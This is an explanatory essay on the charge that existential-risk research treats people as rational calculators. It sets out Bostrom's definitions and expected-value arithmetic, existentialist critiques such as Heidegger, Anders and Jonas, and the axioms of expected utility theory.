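# The criticism that existential-risk research treats people as rational calculators

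## Existential-risk research and four claims made against it

Existential-risk research is the study of events that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics, asteroid impacts and the creation of machines far more intelligent than people. It became a field in the early 2000s, largely through the work of Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford. Critics accuse its researchers of treating people as rational calculators and leaving out emotion, meaning and irrational motives. This criticism combines separate claims made by different writers, and no single text makes all of them.

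### What counts as an existential risk

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, gave the definition the field still uses. A risk is existential if an adverse outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". This covers both extinction and futures in which people survive but permanently lose most of what they could have become. One of his examples of the latter is a world government that uses surveillance or mind control to stop progress forever. A disaster can be horrible without being existential. He wrote that a world war fought with conventional weapons would be horrible but humanity could recover from it, and a genocide annihilates a people without ending the species.

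In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom restated the definition, adding that the extinction has to be "premature" and the lost potential has to be for "desirable" development. He also listed four ways humanity could fail. It could go extinct, stagnate forever below the technological level it could have reached, reach that level in a dismal and irreparable way, or reach it with good prospects and then ruin them. Calling a future dismal requires some view about what is good, and Bostrom accepts that the concept is "in part an evaluative notion". Researchers therefore need a theory of value before they can finish listing the dangers.

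In Bostrom's definition, "humanity" does not mean the biological species. He argues that it might be very desirable for people to use technology to change themselves into something else, and that losing every chance of such a change might itself be an existential catastrophe. Here he draws on transhumanism, the view that people should be free to use technology to go beyond present human limits.

Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, gave a shorter definition in his book *The Precipice* (2020): an existential risk "threatens the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Schuster and Woods (2021) quote that sentence in *Calamity Theory*, a book-length critique of the field, in the chapter *Endgame Philosophy*. They object that a mere plateau then counts as a failure. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, an article published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies,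 found that writers more often use the term for extinction alone. Which sense a critic has in mind matters, because some objections to the talk of "potential" do not apply to a plain wish that people should not die out.

### Longtermism and the maxipok rule

Bostrom sets these disasters apart because they would destroy humanity's future. He borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everybody. Parfit believed that most people see the greater difference between peace and the first war. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years.

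Longtermism generalises that thought into the position that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. The philosopher Alice Crary, an opponent, describes it in *The toxic ideology of longtermism* as the view that humanity stands at a crossroads between self-destruction and a glorious future, and that people should therefore prioritise threats to the survival of civilisation. People can study existential risk without accepting longtermism, for example because they want to prevent a nuclear war for the sake of those who would die in it.

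The link is tighter in the other direction. Strong longtermism holds that effects on the far future matter most, and Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* calls it "a natural thought" that someone who accepts this view should work solely on existential risk. The article traces the thought to Bostrom's 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste", which argued that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four" for a certain kind of utilitarian. This utilitarian ranks outcomes by the total wellbeing in them and treats a one-in-ten chance of a benefit as worth exactly a tenth of it.

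Bostrom also has a rule for putting this priority into practice, which he named maxipok in 2002 and restated in 2013. The rule is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Bostrom limits it in two ways that his critics do not always mention. He offers it for occasions when someone acts "out of an impersonal concern for humankind as a whole", which excludes most everyday actions, and he calls it a "rule of thumb", since there are moral ends other than preventing catastrophe. In 2002 he also described it as "a kind of satisficing rule", meaning one for securing something good enough. Although maxipok maximises a probability, it does not rank the OK outcomes against each other, so by itself it does not require anyone to fill the galaxy with happy people.

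### A sample of the reasoning

The argument for the rule does depend on large numbers, and one calculation from the 2013 article shows the kind of reasoning critics have in mind. It uses expected value, which is found by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. A one-in-ten chance of saving fifty people has an expected value of five lives.

Bostrom takes Parfit's billion years and assumes that at least a billion people could live on Earth sustainably throughout. That makes 10^18 years of human life, or about 10^16 lives of a century each. Now suppose that some policy lowers the probability of existential catastrophe by one millionth of one percentage point. A percentage point is 10^-2, and a millionth of that is 10^-8. The policy is then worth

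10^16 lives × 10^-8 = 10^8 lives,

which is a hundred million lives, from a change in probability too small for anybody to notice.

In a less cautious estimate, Bostrom assumes that people settle other planets and future minds run on computers, and he puts the lower bound at 10^52 lives of ordinary length. He gives that figure a 1 per cent chance of being right and considers reducing the risk by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point, or 10^-20. He reports an expected value of 10^20 lives and writes that one might argue that even the tiniest reduction of existential risk has a greater expected value than saving a billion people for certain. His inputs actually multiply to 10^30. The error doesn't affect his argument, but it helps show why the argument makes people uneasy, since the figure can be off by a factor of ten billion without changing the conclusion.

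Bostrom states that the calculation assumes lives usually have significant positive value, and that this value adds up, so that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one. It also assumes that it makes no difference when a life takes place, or whether the person already exists or will exist only if others choose well. He presents these assumptions as simplifications of "one important class" of moral theories, says that one could relax them, and admits in a note that how to treat extremely small chances is an unresolved problem. Later in the article he gives other kinds of reasons for preventing catastrophe, including the philosopher Robert Adams's idea of the human future as a vast shared project to which people owe some loyalty.

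The multiplication also works only if the policy lowers the total risk over the whole billion years by 10^-8. If a policy makes this century slightly safer and later centuries stay as dangerous as before, humanity may still lose most of the 10^16 lives. The philosopher David Thorstad has written a series on errors in estimates of this sort. In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, he opens with Bostrom's calculation and sets out to show how such estimates came to be inflated.

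### What "rational agent" means

Much of the disagreement is about the word "rational", which has a narrow technical sense and several loose ones. In decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, an agent is rational if its preferences obey certain rules of consistency. For example, someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water should prefer tea to water. When a person's preferences obey all the rules (the axioms of utility theory, of which this is the simplest), a theorist can represent them by a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to the outcomes the person prefers. The theorist can then describe the person as choosing whatever has the highest expected utility, even if the person knows nothing about these numbers.

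So a rational agent need not be calculating, selfish or unemotional. A grandmother who has never multiplied anything by a probability can satisfy the rules if her choices are consistent with one another. She may be willing to sell her house to pay for a grandchild's operation, and her preferences may come from love, dread or a promise to her dead husband. A selfish, unemotional man who calculates everything still breaks the rules if he prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

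Critics of existential-risk research often use "rational" in a nontechnical sense. In one passage, Schuster and Woods gloss it as "quantification and mathematical calculation" and mention the probability theory that insurers use. That is a fair description of Bostrom's arithmetic, but not of a rational agent in the technical sense.

Bostrom's arithmetic does not include such an agent either. He notes that one could measure a risk using a particular person's utility function, which might suit an adviser to that person, but he chooses an ethical standard because he wants to know what society's priorities ought to be. The grandmother may care intensely about her own descendants for two generations and hardly at all about strangers a million years from now. Those preferences can be consistent, and she can turn down a policy worth 10^8 expected lives without breaking any rule of decision theory.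 Bostrom would need a moral argument to change her mind, and those rules do not supply one.

Bostrom does invoke an ideal of reason when he uses "probability" to mean roughly the degree of belief that "an ideally reasonable observer" should have on the present evidence. This is a standard for whoever assesses the risk, and it does not imply that presidents, generals or voters will meet it.

### The four claims

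With those senses apart, the accusation divides into four.

1. *Researchers treat human existence as an optimisation problem.* This is a claim about what it is to be human. Schuster and Woods, for example, charge in *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk* that Bostrom's long-term proposals amount to a case for trying to "de-existentialize the human", and Hecker's dissertation, *Existential Risk and the Technological Understanding of Being*, sets the field beside Martin Heidegger, Hannah Arendt and Günther Anders, who wrote on technology and human agency after the war.

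2. *They reduce value to a quantity that leaves out meaning and attachment.* Here the dispute is about what is good. In the calculation above, for example, a life enters as one unit out of 10^16, and no term in the product records whom anybody loved or what they lived for.

3. *They treat emotion as an error in judging risk.* This concerns how people should form their judgements. Bostrom, for example, lists among the obstacles to action the "scope insensitivity of our moral sentiments", meaning that feeling does not grow in step with the number of victims; a critic may reply that the feeling was tracking something other than the number.

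4. *They predict that people will act rationally.* Unlike the others, this is a claim about forecasts, and events can bear it out or refute it. In 2002, for example, Bostrom described how rivals armed with nanotechnology (machines built atom by atom) would have "dominant incentives" to escalate and then to strike first, so that each side's sensible choice leads to war. The same paper also contains a "tyrant, terrorist, or lunatic" who makes a doomsday virus, so the charge does not fit even this one author throughout.

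Answering one of these criticisms does not necessarily answer another. If psychologists proved that human feeling cannot keep up with large numbers, Bostrom would have the stronger case in the dispute over emotion and judgement, but it would remain open whether a sum of lives captures what is worth saving. If a philosopher found a good way to count love and achievement in the total, that would largely answer the criticism about value, but it would not fix a forecast that assumed generals would be level-headed.

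The critics divide along these lines, and some of them want more rational scrutiny of the field. Højme (2019), in *Whose Survival?*, draws on Theodor Adorno and Max Horkheimer, two German critics of the Enlightenment, and counts maxipok among the pillars of Bostrom's position. He argues that transhumanism falls back into myth while trying to surpass the human condition, which is nearly the opposite of accusing it of being too rational. Schuster and Woods accept that people "should be able to use calculative reason in assessing existential risks", but object to giving it sovereignty. Cremer and Kemp, in *Democratising Risk*, ask researchers to state their moral assumptions openly and to adopt the latest methods of risk assessment from other fields. Thorstad looks for mistakes in the calculations, and a person can accept all his corrections and still think that calculation is the right way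 to decide.

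## The existentialist charge that life is treated as an optimisation problem

Readers of existentialism, the philosophical tradition that starts from the experience of living a life and having to decide what to do with it, are the main source of the claim that researchers treat human existence as an optimisation problem. Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods, who teach literature and media studies in Canada, make the case at length in "The Existential Roots of Existential Risk", the third chapter of *Calamity Theory*. They write that nobody in the field discusses what "existential" means, and that researchers use it as shorthand for the existence of humanity as a whole while ignoring the philosophers who made it a technical term. Schuster and Woods think the omission matters because Nick Bostrom's plans for the long run would, in their view, abolish the condition those philosophers were describing.

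### The argument in steps

The chapter moves between many thinkers and never lays its argument out in order. It runs roughly like this:

1. A human life has a first-person side that no third-person description fully captures.
2. People care about things and find meaning in them because they are finite: they will die, and they can lose what they love.
3. Bostrom's long-term programme aims to replace this exposed and uncertain condition with one that is predictable, calculated and far more intelligent.
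4. So the programme, if it succeeded, would remove what makes care and meaning possible. It would "de-existentialize" the human.

The complaint about the word is not one of the premises, and whether these four steps hold does not depend on whether researchers in the field have read any existentialism.

Step 1 goes back to Søren Kierkegaard, the nineteenth-century Danish philosopher who treated existence as a problem for the person living it. A widow and her doctor may agree on every fact about her sleep and blood pressure, yet she still knows something about her grief that is missing from his notes. A century later, Simone de Beauvoir called this situation an "irreducible ambiguity". A person is both a subject who chooses and a body that a virus can infect, and neither description replaces the other. Schuster and Woods keep this premise modest. They accept that science can learn a good deal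 about subjective life, and they say existentialists need not take sides on whether the mind is physical.

Step 1 is a modest premise and gives the existentialists only limited support. Optimising something requires a measure of it, and if step 1 is right, any measure of human lives leaves something out. But doctors are right to use thermometers, which leave out nearly everything about having a fever. Step 1 gives us a reason to distrust anybody who mistakes the measure for the life, but it doesn't show that we should stop measuring.

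The argument depends more on step 2, which comes from the German philosopher Martin Heidegger. In *Being and Time* (1927), he argued that people find themselves already involved in a situation where things matter, rather than first observing neutral objects and then attaching values to them. A parent, for example, hears a cough in the next room as something to get up for. Heidegger called this involvement care and linked it to finitude. Schuster and Woods adopt the idea with reservations. They mention his fascism and anti-Semitism, remark that the human being in his book has no sex, race or parents and never eats, and add that care can oppress people as well as sustain them.

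They use chess to show what removing finitude would mean. They ask whether there is still a game if a program always wins, since play requires that the players can't foresee how it will go. They fear that a superintelligence able to solve every problem would do the same to life. The comparison is less gloomy than they suppose, since large numbers of people kept playing chess with each other after machines became unbeatable.

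The move from step 3 to step 4 has a deeper problem, because "finite" can mean more than one thing. A drug that stopped ageing would spare a woman death from old age, but she could still drown, lose her best friend in a quarrel, or spend forty years on a book that fails. Schuster and Woods quote the philosopher Emmanuel Lévinas, who held that a being without anxiety would be infinite, and that the idea of such a being contradicts itself. They also point out that even transhuman minds would face the eventual disintegration of matter throughout the universe. If both points are right, no technology can abolish finitude, and Bostrom's posthumans would still have plenty to be anxious about. People might still do great damage while chasing something impossible, which is a serious charge but a different one from saying that they would succeed and lose all meaning.

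### Two senses of one word

A defender of the field can answer the complaint about vocabulary by saying that "existential" has two senses, and that research using one need not address the other. Bostrom uses the word for whether humanity exists and keeps its potential, while Beauvoir uses it for what existing is like. Schuster and Woods sometimes slide between the two, most plainly when they write that for Bostrom "the greatest existential risk is to remain existential". This amounts to saying that the greatest threat to humanity's future is that people stay finite and exposed. The claim has some basis, since Bostrom does count a permanent failure to develop as a catastrophe, but the wordplay obscures the risk of extinction.

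The same ambiguity affects the strongest moral objection in *Endgame Philosophy*, which is to Bostrom's exclusion of genocide. The paper follows the political theorist Hannah Arendt in arguing that people driven out of political life altogether have lost their "existential condition", and that those who commit genocide are trying to remake what it is to be human. Someone can accept all of this and still need a separate term for events that leave no survivors. The objection has more force against Bostrom's tone, because he could have defined his terms without calling the worst disasters so far "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life".

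Preventing extinction also leaves individual mortality unchanged. The 10^16 lives in Bostrom's cautious estimate would all end in death, and the people living them would still get attached to others and lose them. Deflecting an asteroid takes nothing away from the existential condition, and it preserves the only creatures known to have one.

So the argument depends on transhumanism, and a person can give up transhumanism and still worry about extinction. Many in the field have done roughly that. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of the field, divides it into four successive "waves" with different definitions and underlying values. Schuster and Woods also acknowledge the change in a podcast interview, The Good Robot's *Transhumanism and Existential Risk with Josh Schuster and Derek Woods*. They explain that their book deals largely with the field's early model, and that many people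 now working under the same name do policy-relevant risk analysis without that model. They defend this focus by saying that the early model still gets most of the press coverage and the online lectures.

### Survival as an engineering problem

In *Existential Risk and the Technological Understanding of Being*, a 2018 Cambridge dissertation in politics, Kim Caspar Hecker argues that existential-risk research turns the future into "a technological optimisation problem". Hecker attributes this to the wish to survive, not to the hope of becoming posthuman, so the criticism would still apply if the field dropped transhumanism.

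The derivation begins with natural disasters. Sooner or later an asteroid, a supervolcano or the death of the sun will kill everyone who has not prepared for it. In principle people could prepare for any of these, by deflecting the asteroid, storing food or moving to another planet, so if one of them does kill everyone, the extinction counts as a human failure. Preparation takes technology, so a society that stopped inventing would be condemning its descendants. Yet researchers in the field also regard new inventions as the greatest danger of the foreseeable future. They therefore can't recommend either stopping or rushing, and are left with managing the order in which inventions arrive. Bostrom calls this differential technological development, which means slowing down the dangerous inventions and speeding up the protective ones. Hecker concludes that this reasoning makes the future of humanity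 and the future of technology the same subject, and reduces ethics and politics to keeping the programme on course.

Hecker quotes the physicist David Deutsch, who shows how natural this way of thinking can seem. Deutsch writes that before people could make fire, some must have died of cold on top of the materials for making one, and that many cholera victims died within sight of a hearth that could have boiled their water. He calls the distinction between natural disasters and disasters of ignorance "parochial". It is hard to disagree with him about cholera, but Hecker worries about somebody who comes to look at everything this way.

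The best evidence for the phrase "optimisation problem" is the definition that Ord and his Oxford colleague Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed in 2015, on which an existential catastrophe is an event that causes "the loss of a large fraction of expected value". They wanted to cover cases such as a totalitarian regime taking over the world and leaving a slight chance of escape, which disappears years later. Their definition counts both the takeover and the loss of that remaining chance as existential catastrophes. If the human future had an expected value of 100 before the takeover and 5 after it, the later event destroys only 5 of the original 100 units, but those 5 are all that was left. The definition therefore represents humanity's future as a number that can fall or rise, and the task is to keep it high.

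Hecker's derivation overlooks time scale, though. Existential-risk researchers themselves consider the chance that nature wipes out humanity in any given century extremely small. Someone who wants humanity to survive the next three hundred years can work to scrap warheads or close a laboratory, neither of which extends human control over nature. Endless invention is necessary only for someone who, like Bostrom, wants humanity to last indefinitely. The argument doesn't apply to the many people who dread nuclear war but have never thought about the death of the sun.

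### Enframing

Hecker draws on Heidegger's later work to explain why this outlook should trouble anyone. Most people would define technology as a human activity and a means to an end. Heidegger thought this definition correct but shallow, like calling the moon a shiny object in the night sky. He wanted to know how people's view of the world has to change before they can see it as full of means to be used for some end.

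Heidegger used the word *Gestell*, usually translated as "enframing", for a way in which things appear to people as stock to be ordered, stored and drawn on more efficiently. He called such stock "standing reserve". To the engineers of a hydroelectric plant, for example, the Rhine appears as a supply of water pressure. No engineer chose this way of seeing rivers, and Heidegger believed that a committee could not end it by decision. He feared that people who had learned to see everything else as stock would eventually see themselves that way too.

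By this standard, Hecker classes existential-risk research as "technological behaviour". Its researchers criticise how people manage technology and propose to manage it better, with safer designs, earlier warnings and a better order of developing technologies, but they do not ask what technology is. Heidegger would have said that they were trying to master technology, which is already a means of mastery, and that each success would draw them further into technological behaviour. He even held that thinking about the future in terms of catastrophe was technological behaviour, because it turns the future into something to calculate and control.

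Hecker then gives two strong replies to Heidegger. First, Heidegger blamed technological ambition on a wish to make human life happy in all respects, but existential-risk researchers can argue for it from the desire to avoid extinction. Second, Heidegger said almost nothing about extinction. He wrote that the explosion of the hydrogen bomb "means little" beside the technological attack on human nature. But if people could find a better relation to the world than enframing, they would have to survive to do so. Someone who accepts Heidegger's whole diagnosis therefore has an excellent reason to prevent nuclear war, yet Heidegger left that person with nothing to do except think and wait.

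### Promethean shame

Hecker finds a version that leaves room for action in the work of Günther Anders, a former student of Heidegger who spent much of his later life writing about the atomic bomb. Anders's main book, *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* (The Obsolescence of the Human Being, 1956), describes what he called Promethean shame, the embarrassment people feel when they compare themselves with their machines and find themselves badly made. One source of it is "the shame of having been born instead of having been made". Anders illustrated this attitude by retelling the myth of Icarus so that Icarus is ballast, and the wings would be free to conquer the skies if only they could drop him.

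According to Hecker, calling technology neutral helps prepare people to feel this shame. If a tool is neither good nor bad, then anything that goes wrong with it must be the fault of someone who designed or used it. The person is seen as the weak part, while the machine is still seen as potentially perfect. Hecker finds this reasoning in writings on what the philosopher Phil Torres calls "agential risk", the danger from any individual or group that might use a powerful technology to end the world. As such technologies get cheaper, fewer people need to cooperate to cause a disaster, and attention moves from the tools to the character of everyone who might use them.

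Some of the resulting proposals are startling. The astronomer Martin Rees imagines growing pressure to act against people whose genes and physiology mark them as likely criminals, before they have done anything. Bostrom has discussed global surveillance. The ethicists Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu see an urgent need to improve humanity's moral character, and consider using drugs or genetic intervention to do it. Earlier critics of utopian schemes said that science can't release people from being what they are. Hecker observes that if these writers are right, people now need that release to survive, because they must alter themselves to make the machines they built for their own purposes safe to have around.

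This is the most convincing part of the existentialist case, because it doesn't depend on anyone wanting to become posthuman. However, it applies only to proposals to adapt people to machines. Governments can also adapt the machines to the people, by restricting who may order dangerous DNA or by refusing to fund a line of research, and Bostrom's differential development includes slowing down harmful inventions. The disagreement is about how long such restraint can last. Bostrom's "technological completion conjecture" is that unless scientific and technological development stops altogether, people will eventually acquire every important capability that technology could provide. On that view, restraint only delays the choice between altering people and risking everything. Anders's nightmare is avoidable if a society can give up one invention for good while it goes on making others, a possibility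 that Bostrom's unproven conjecture rules out.

### Jonas's duty

Hans Jonas, another student of Heidegger, drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same tradition. In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979, he argued that technology had changed ethics by putting the human condition itself at risk. Because philosophers could no longer assume, as earlier ones could, that there would always be people, he proposed a new duty: "Do not compromise the conditions for an indefinite continuation of humanity on earth".

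Jonas's reason, as Schuster and Woods explain it, is that human beings are capable of responsibility, and this capacity obliges them to ensure that beings capable of responsibility continue to exist. He recognised no further duty to perfect people, end all suffering or reach utopia, and he thought that only changeable and perishable things can be objects of responsibility.

Unlike Bostrom's arithmetic, Jonas's duty gives people nothing to maximise. A billion responsible people on one planet satisfy it as well as a trillion spread across the galaxy, and a civilisation that never leaves Earth has not failed. Yet the duty forbids gambling with extinction as firmly as maxipok does. An existentialist who follows Jonas can therefore share the field's central concern while rejecting its view that people are obliged to fulfil a potential.

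The duty also has weak points. Jonas presented its central principle as an axiom that people will "readily" affirm, and he has little to offer someone who doesn't. He also required that the future contain a humanity "worthy of the human name", and whoever applies that test will need a theory of what is worthy, just as Bostrom needs one of what is desirable. Schuster and Woods hesitate over his reference to "all future time" and suggest that political thinkers might do better with an arbitrary middling period such as a hundred thousand years. And if a government can afford to guard against pandemics or supervolcanoes, but not both, it can't use Jonas's principle to choose between them, because that choice requires probabilities.

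### Ranking lives by intelligence

Claire Colebrook, a literary theorist, makes a complaint separate from any about finitude. In "Lives Worth Living: Extinction, Persons, Disability", which Schuster and Woods discuss, she argues that Bostrom identifies humanity with an ability, intelligence, so that losing it counts as extinction while destroying a people is "merely" genocide. She thinks anyone who treats intelligence as the thing to be saved has begun to sort lives into better and worse, and people who claimed superior intelligence have a long record of violence against those they ranked below themselves.

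Bostrom's calculation doesn't support her, because each of the 10^16 lives counts the same, whether it belongs to a physicist or to someone with a severe cognitive disability. His definition refers to "intelligent life", but that can be a threshold that identifies a kind of creature without ranking its members. His 2002 list of dangers supports her better. *Endgame Philosophy* notes that the list includes "dysgenic pressures", the worry that humanity might decline because its less gifted members have more children. Holding that worry requires ranking people by intelligence, even if Bostrom placed it low on the list.

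Colebrook also criticises the existentialists. Heidegger taught that humans have a world, that animals are poor in world and that stones have none, and she sees this as another hierarchy with humans at the top. Schuster and Woods concede that the notion of care they rely on carries such exclusions, and propose to keep it while criticising it.

### Why accept what is given?

All these critics assume that people should hesitate to change some part of the human condition. Ray Brassier, a philosopher who works with Marxism and the sciences, rejects this assumption. He wants to use technology to remake human life and create a more just world, and he asks what is "reasonable about accepting birth, suffering, and death" as facts nobody may alter.

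Brassier rejects his opponents' claim that there is a fragile balance between what is given to people and what they make of it. As Schuster and Woods explain, human beings are already mixtures of the given and the made, since they depend on tools, language and the microbes inside them. The history of medicine supports his view. Nobody now thinks that a woman who gives birth safely has lost part of her humanity, yet for most of history mothers often died in childbirth, and somebody might have said that this danger gave birth its gravity. Brassier also denies that meaning comes from death. Humanity will eventually die out whatever anyone does, and in his view this shows that the purposes people find in life are temporary and that nothing in the universe supports them.

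Schuster and Woods answer that even without a sacred balance, it doesn't follow that people should revise everything. They add that if the universe is as purposeless as Brassier believes, he can't make the progress of reason a compulsory project either. Their best answer is that people who remake themselves may produce something they can no longer control or undo, and so lose the ability to revise their condition at all. This is persuasive, but it isn't specifically existentialist. A technology that could permanently close off humanity's options is an existential risk in Bostrom's sense, so the critics rely on the concept they set out to criticise when they explain what is wrong with remaking the human being.

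Anders Sandberg, one of Bostrom's colleagues at Oxford, informally polled transhumanists and reported that many were "clearly existentialist in outlook" and had come to transhumanism in search of a meaningful life. His poll makes it harder to argue that transhumanists regard existence as a sum to maximise. It can't show that enhancement would give them the meaning they were looking for, because it was informal and covered only people already committed to the movement.

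Schuster and Woods dismiss this as self-centred myth-making that tries to use the existential condition to escape from it. But Sartre put freedom at the centre of existentialism, and someone who freely decides to alter her body seems to be exercising it. They accept this in other cases, speaking approvingly of trans people and feminists who claim the freedom to "hack" the body. Their objection to transhumanism at that point is that making a technology widely available does not make it free, consensual and universal. This is a demand for justice that a transhumanist could accept.

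### Calculation and responsibility

In *X-risk*, the historian of ideas Moynihan (2020) argues that worrying about extinction is a modern achievement that owes little to religious prophecies of the end. He says people needed the sciences and the philosophical upheavals of the Enlightenment before they could form the thought, and that in taking it seriously they act as "rational, responsible, and future-oriented" beings. His timeline *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction* (2020) presents today's attempts to measure and reduce such threats as part of a project more than two centuries old. If Moynihan is right, a person who estimates the chance of a pandemic is taking responsibility for her situation, as existentialists urge people to do.

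The existentialists were responding to the same discovery. Kierkegaard opened *Fear and Trembling* in 1843 by imagining generations that replace one another like leaves in a forest, all destined for oblivion, and asked how anyone could bear it. Thirty years later Friedrich Nietzsche began an essay with a fable about clever animals who invented knowledge on a star that soon went cold. Both men went on to ask how an individual should live with this knowledge. Risk researchers ask how to postpone extinction, and one person can ask both questions. In *Elites Against Extinction*, a review of Moynihan's book, Harper (2021) objects that ideas about human extinction and how to prevent it have a dark history. The objection is a useful corrective to a proud account of that history, but the history can't settle whether the calculations are sound.

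Schuster and Woods think calculation has a place in assessing risks. They write that no way of reasoning avoids it entirely, including Colebrook's, and that lasting institutions of justice have to calculate rights and reciprocal claims. They credit technology, along with practices of care, with making recent catastrophes survivable, and they would welcome living with some kinds of superintelligence. Burton, in *Thinking with Whitehead about Existential Risk*, likewise grants that sorting catastrophes into types and estimating their probabilities has "clear heuristic value", because officials can plan on that basis. But he warns against leaving out intuition and feeling, and he fears that people who get used to thinking of a catastrophe as a single event, which either happens or doesn't, will stop watching the process that leads up to it. One could reply that analysts should set priorities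 by probability, and study processes when they want to intervene. Burton doubts that anyone can keep the two habits apart for long, because so much of what shapes people's thinking is unconscious.

In their interview with The Good Robot, Schuster and Woods give an example of what they think calculation alone leaves out. They recall a lecture in which a well-known scholar of existential risk discussed making volcanoes erupt on command to cool the atmosphere. Most of those volcanoes, they say, are on islands where indigenous people live, and the lecturer never mentioned asking them.

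## What a utility function assumes about a person

A lecturer who never mentions asking the islanders has left something out, but the omission may not come from his mathematics. Researchers who multiply values by probabilities rely on expected utility theory, which usually rests on a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. The theorem starts from four rules about preferences. One way to find out what it assumes about people is to look for sensible people who break those rules.

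### The four axioms

A woman's father is dying abroad, and she has just won a post she has worked towards for years. In outcome A she stays with her father until he dies, in B she takes up the post, and in C she ends up with neither. She prefers A to B and B to C. She can have B for certain by staying where she is. If she flies home she loses the post, and she may arrive too late, so flying is a gamble between A and C. Suppose she would fly if her chance of arriving in time were 80 per cent, take the post if it were 60 per cent, and be indifferent if it were 70 per cent.

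The axioms apply both to sure outcomes such as B and to gambles such as the flight. Here X, Y and Z stand for any of these options:

1. *Completeness.* For any X and Y, she finds X at least as good as Y, or Y at least as good as X. If both hold, she is indifferent.
2. *Transitivity.* If she finds X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, she finds X at least as good as Z.
3. *Continuity.* If she finds X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, there is some probability p at which she is indifferent between having Y for certain and a gamble that yields X with probability p and Z with probability 1 − p.
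4. *Independence.* She finds X at least as good as Y exactly when she finds a gamble between X and Z at least as good as the same gamble with Y in place of X. This holds for any Z and for any chance of X above zero.

Completeness and transitivity let her rank the options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the usual argument for transitivity, which is that a trader could exploit anyone who violated it. A man who strictly prefers A to C, but finds B at least as good as A and C at least as good as B, will swap A for B, swap B for C, and then pay to get A back. Continuity guarantees that a figure like her 70 per cent exists. Independence means that her choice between two gambles should not depend on what they have in common.

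The theorem is that her preferences obey all four axioms if and only if there is a function u, which gives each outcome a number, such that she finds one gamble at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high. The expected utility of a gamble with outcomes O₁, O₂ and so on, and probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, is

p₁ × u(O₁) + p₂ × u(O₂) + …

To build the function, a theorist gives her best outcome the number 1 and her worst the number 0, so that u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0. She is indifferent between B and a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of A and a 30 per cent chance of C, so

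u(B) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

More complicated gambles reduce to this simple kind. Suppose an option offers a 20 per cent chance of A, a 50 per cent chance of B and a 30 per cent chance of C. Since B is as good to her as a 70 per cent chance of A, independence lets the theorist replace B with that chance. The option then gives her a 55 per cent chance of A (0.2 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.55). That is less than 70 per cent, so she would rather have B for certain.

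### What the numbers mean

Like the grandmother who would sell her house to pay for a grandchild's operation, the woman need not have done any of this arithmetic, and love may be her only reason for the ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a "common misconception" that a utility function cannot reflect ethical considerations, and attributes the misconception to the selfish preferences common in economic models.

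The theorist also chose 0 and 1 for convenience. Multiplying every utility by 4 and adding 1 would give 5 for A, 3.8 for B and 1 for C, and would describe her preferences equally well. The 0.7 means that the post lies seven tenths of the way from her worst outcome to her best, not that she values it seven tenths as much as her father.

The theorem also doesn't let anyone add her utilities to another person's. Suppose her brother faces the same three outcomes, ranks them the same way and is also indifferent at 70 per cent. His utilities will be the same as hers, even though he may care much less than she does about which outcome he gets. Nick Bostrom's sum of 10^16 future lives adds up the value of different people's lives, so he needs a common unit. Von Neumann and Morgenstern don't provide one, so he has to get it from a theory of wellbeing.

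### The analyst and the people in the futures

The person assumed to maximise expected value in an argument about extinction might be the analyst, who ranks possible futures and recommends the policy with the best prospects, or an ordinary person living in one of those futures. Bostrom's argument requires an analyst with a consistent ranking and some probabilities, and it works just as well if everyone else acts irrationally.

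A health official planning for an epidemic, for example, may expect a fifth of the population to refuse a vaccine out of fear. She accounts for their fear when estimating how far the disease will spread, and orders more masks. She is maximising utility, and her plan is better because it allows for people who aren't. An analyst estimating the risk of nuclear war can likewise account for the chance that an officer launches in a panic.

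People easily confuse how people choose with how they should choose, because economists have long used one theory for both. *Rationality, preferences, and utility theory*, a textbook chapter, observes that many of economists' generalisations about how people do choose are also claims about how they ought to choose. A reader who learned the theory in economics may reasonably suspect that anyone who maximises expected value also believes that other people do.

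One well-known argument for adding up value across people does assume that those people are rational. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi imagined a population and an impartial observer, all with preferences that obey the axioms. He proved that if the observer is indifferent between two options whenever everyone in the population is, her utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs. A researcher who defends Bostrom's sum this way has to assume that the people are rational as well as the analyst. She can avoid that assumption by applying the axioms to how good each prospect is for a person, regardless of what that person prefers, but then she has to say what makes a prospect good for someone.

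The distinction answers the complaint that existential-risk research requires everyone to be a calculator. But the analyst herself is still open to criticism, because she claims that her own ranking should obey the axioms, and there are good reasons to doubt that.

### Refusing to gamble

The woman has a sister, who is already at their father's bedside. The sister's employer will keep her job open if she comes in for an afternoon to sign a contract, but there is a small chance that her father will die while she is out. She would be glad to keep the job, but she won't go if there is any chance of missing his death, even one in a million.

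Her preferences break the continuity axiom. Let D be the outcome in which she is with her father when he dies and also keeps her job. She prefers D to A, and A to C. Continuity requires some probability p at which she is indifferent between A for certain and a gamble that yields D with probability p and C otherwise. But she prefers A to the gamble unless p is 1, when D is certain and she prefers the gamble. She is never indifferent, so no utility function describes her. Whatever utilities a theorist assigned to D, A and C, a high enough p below 1 would give the gamble a greater expected utility than A, and she would still turn it down.

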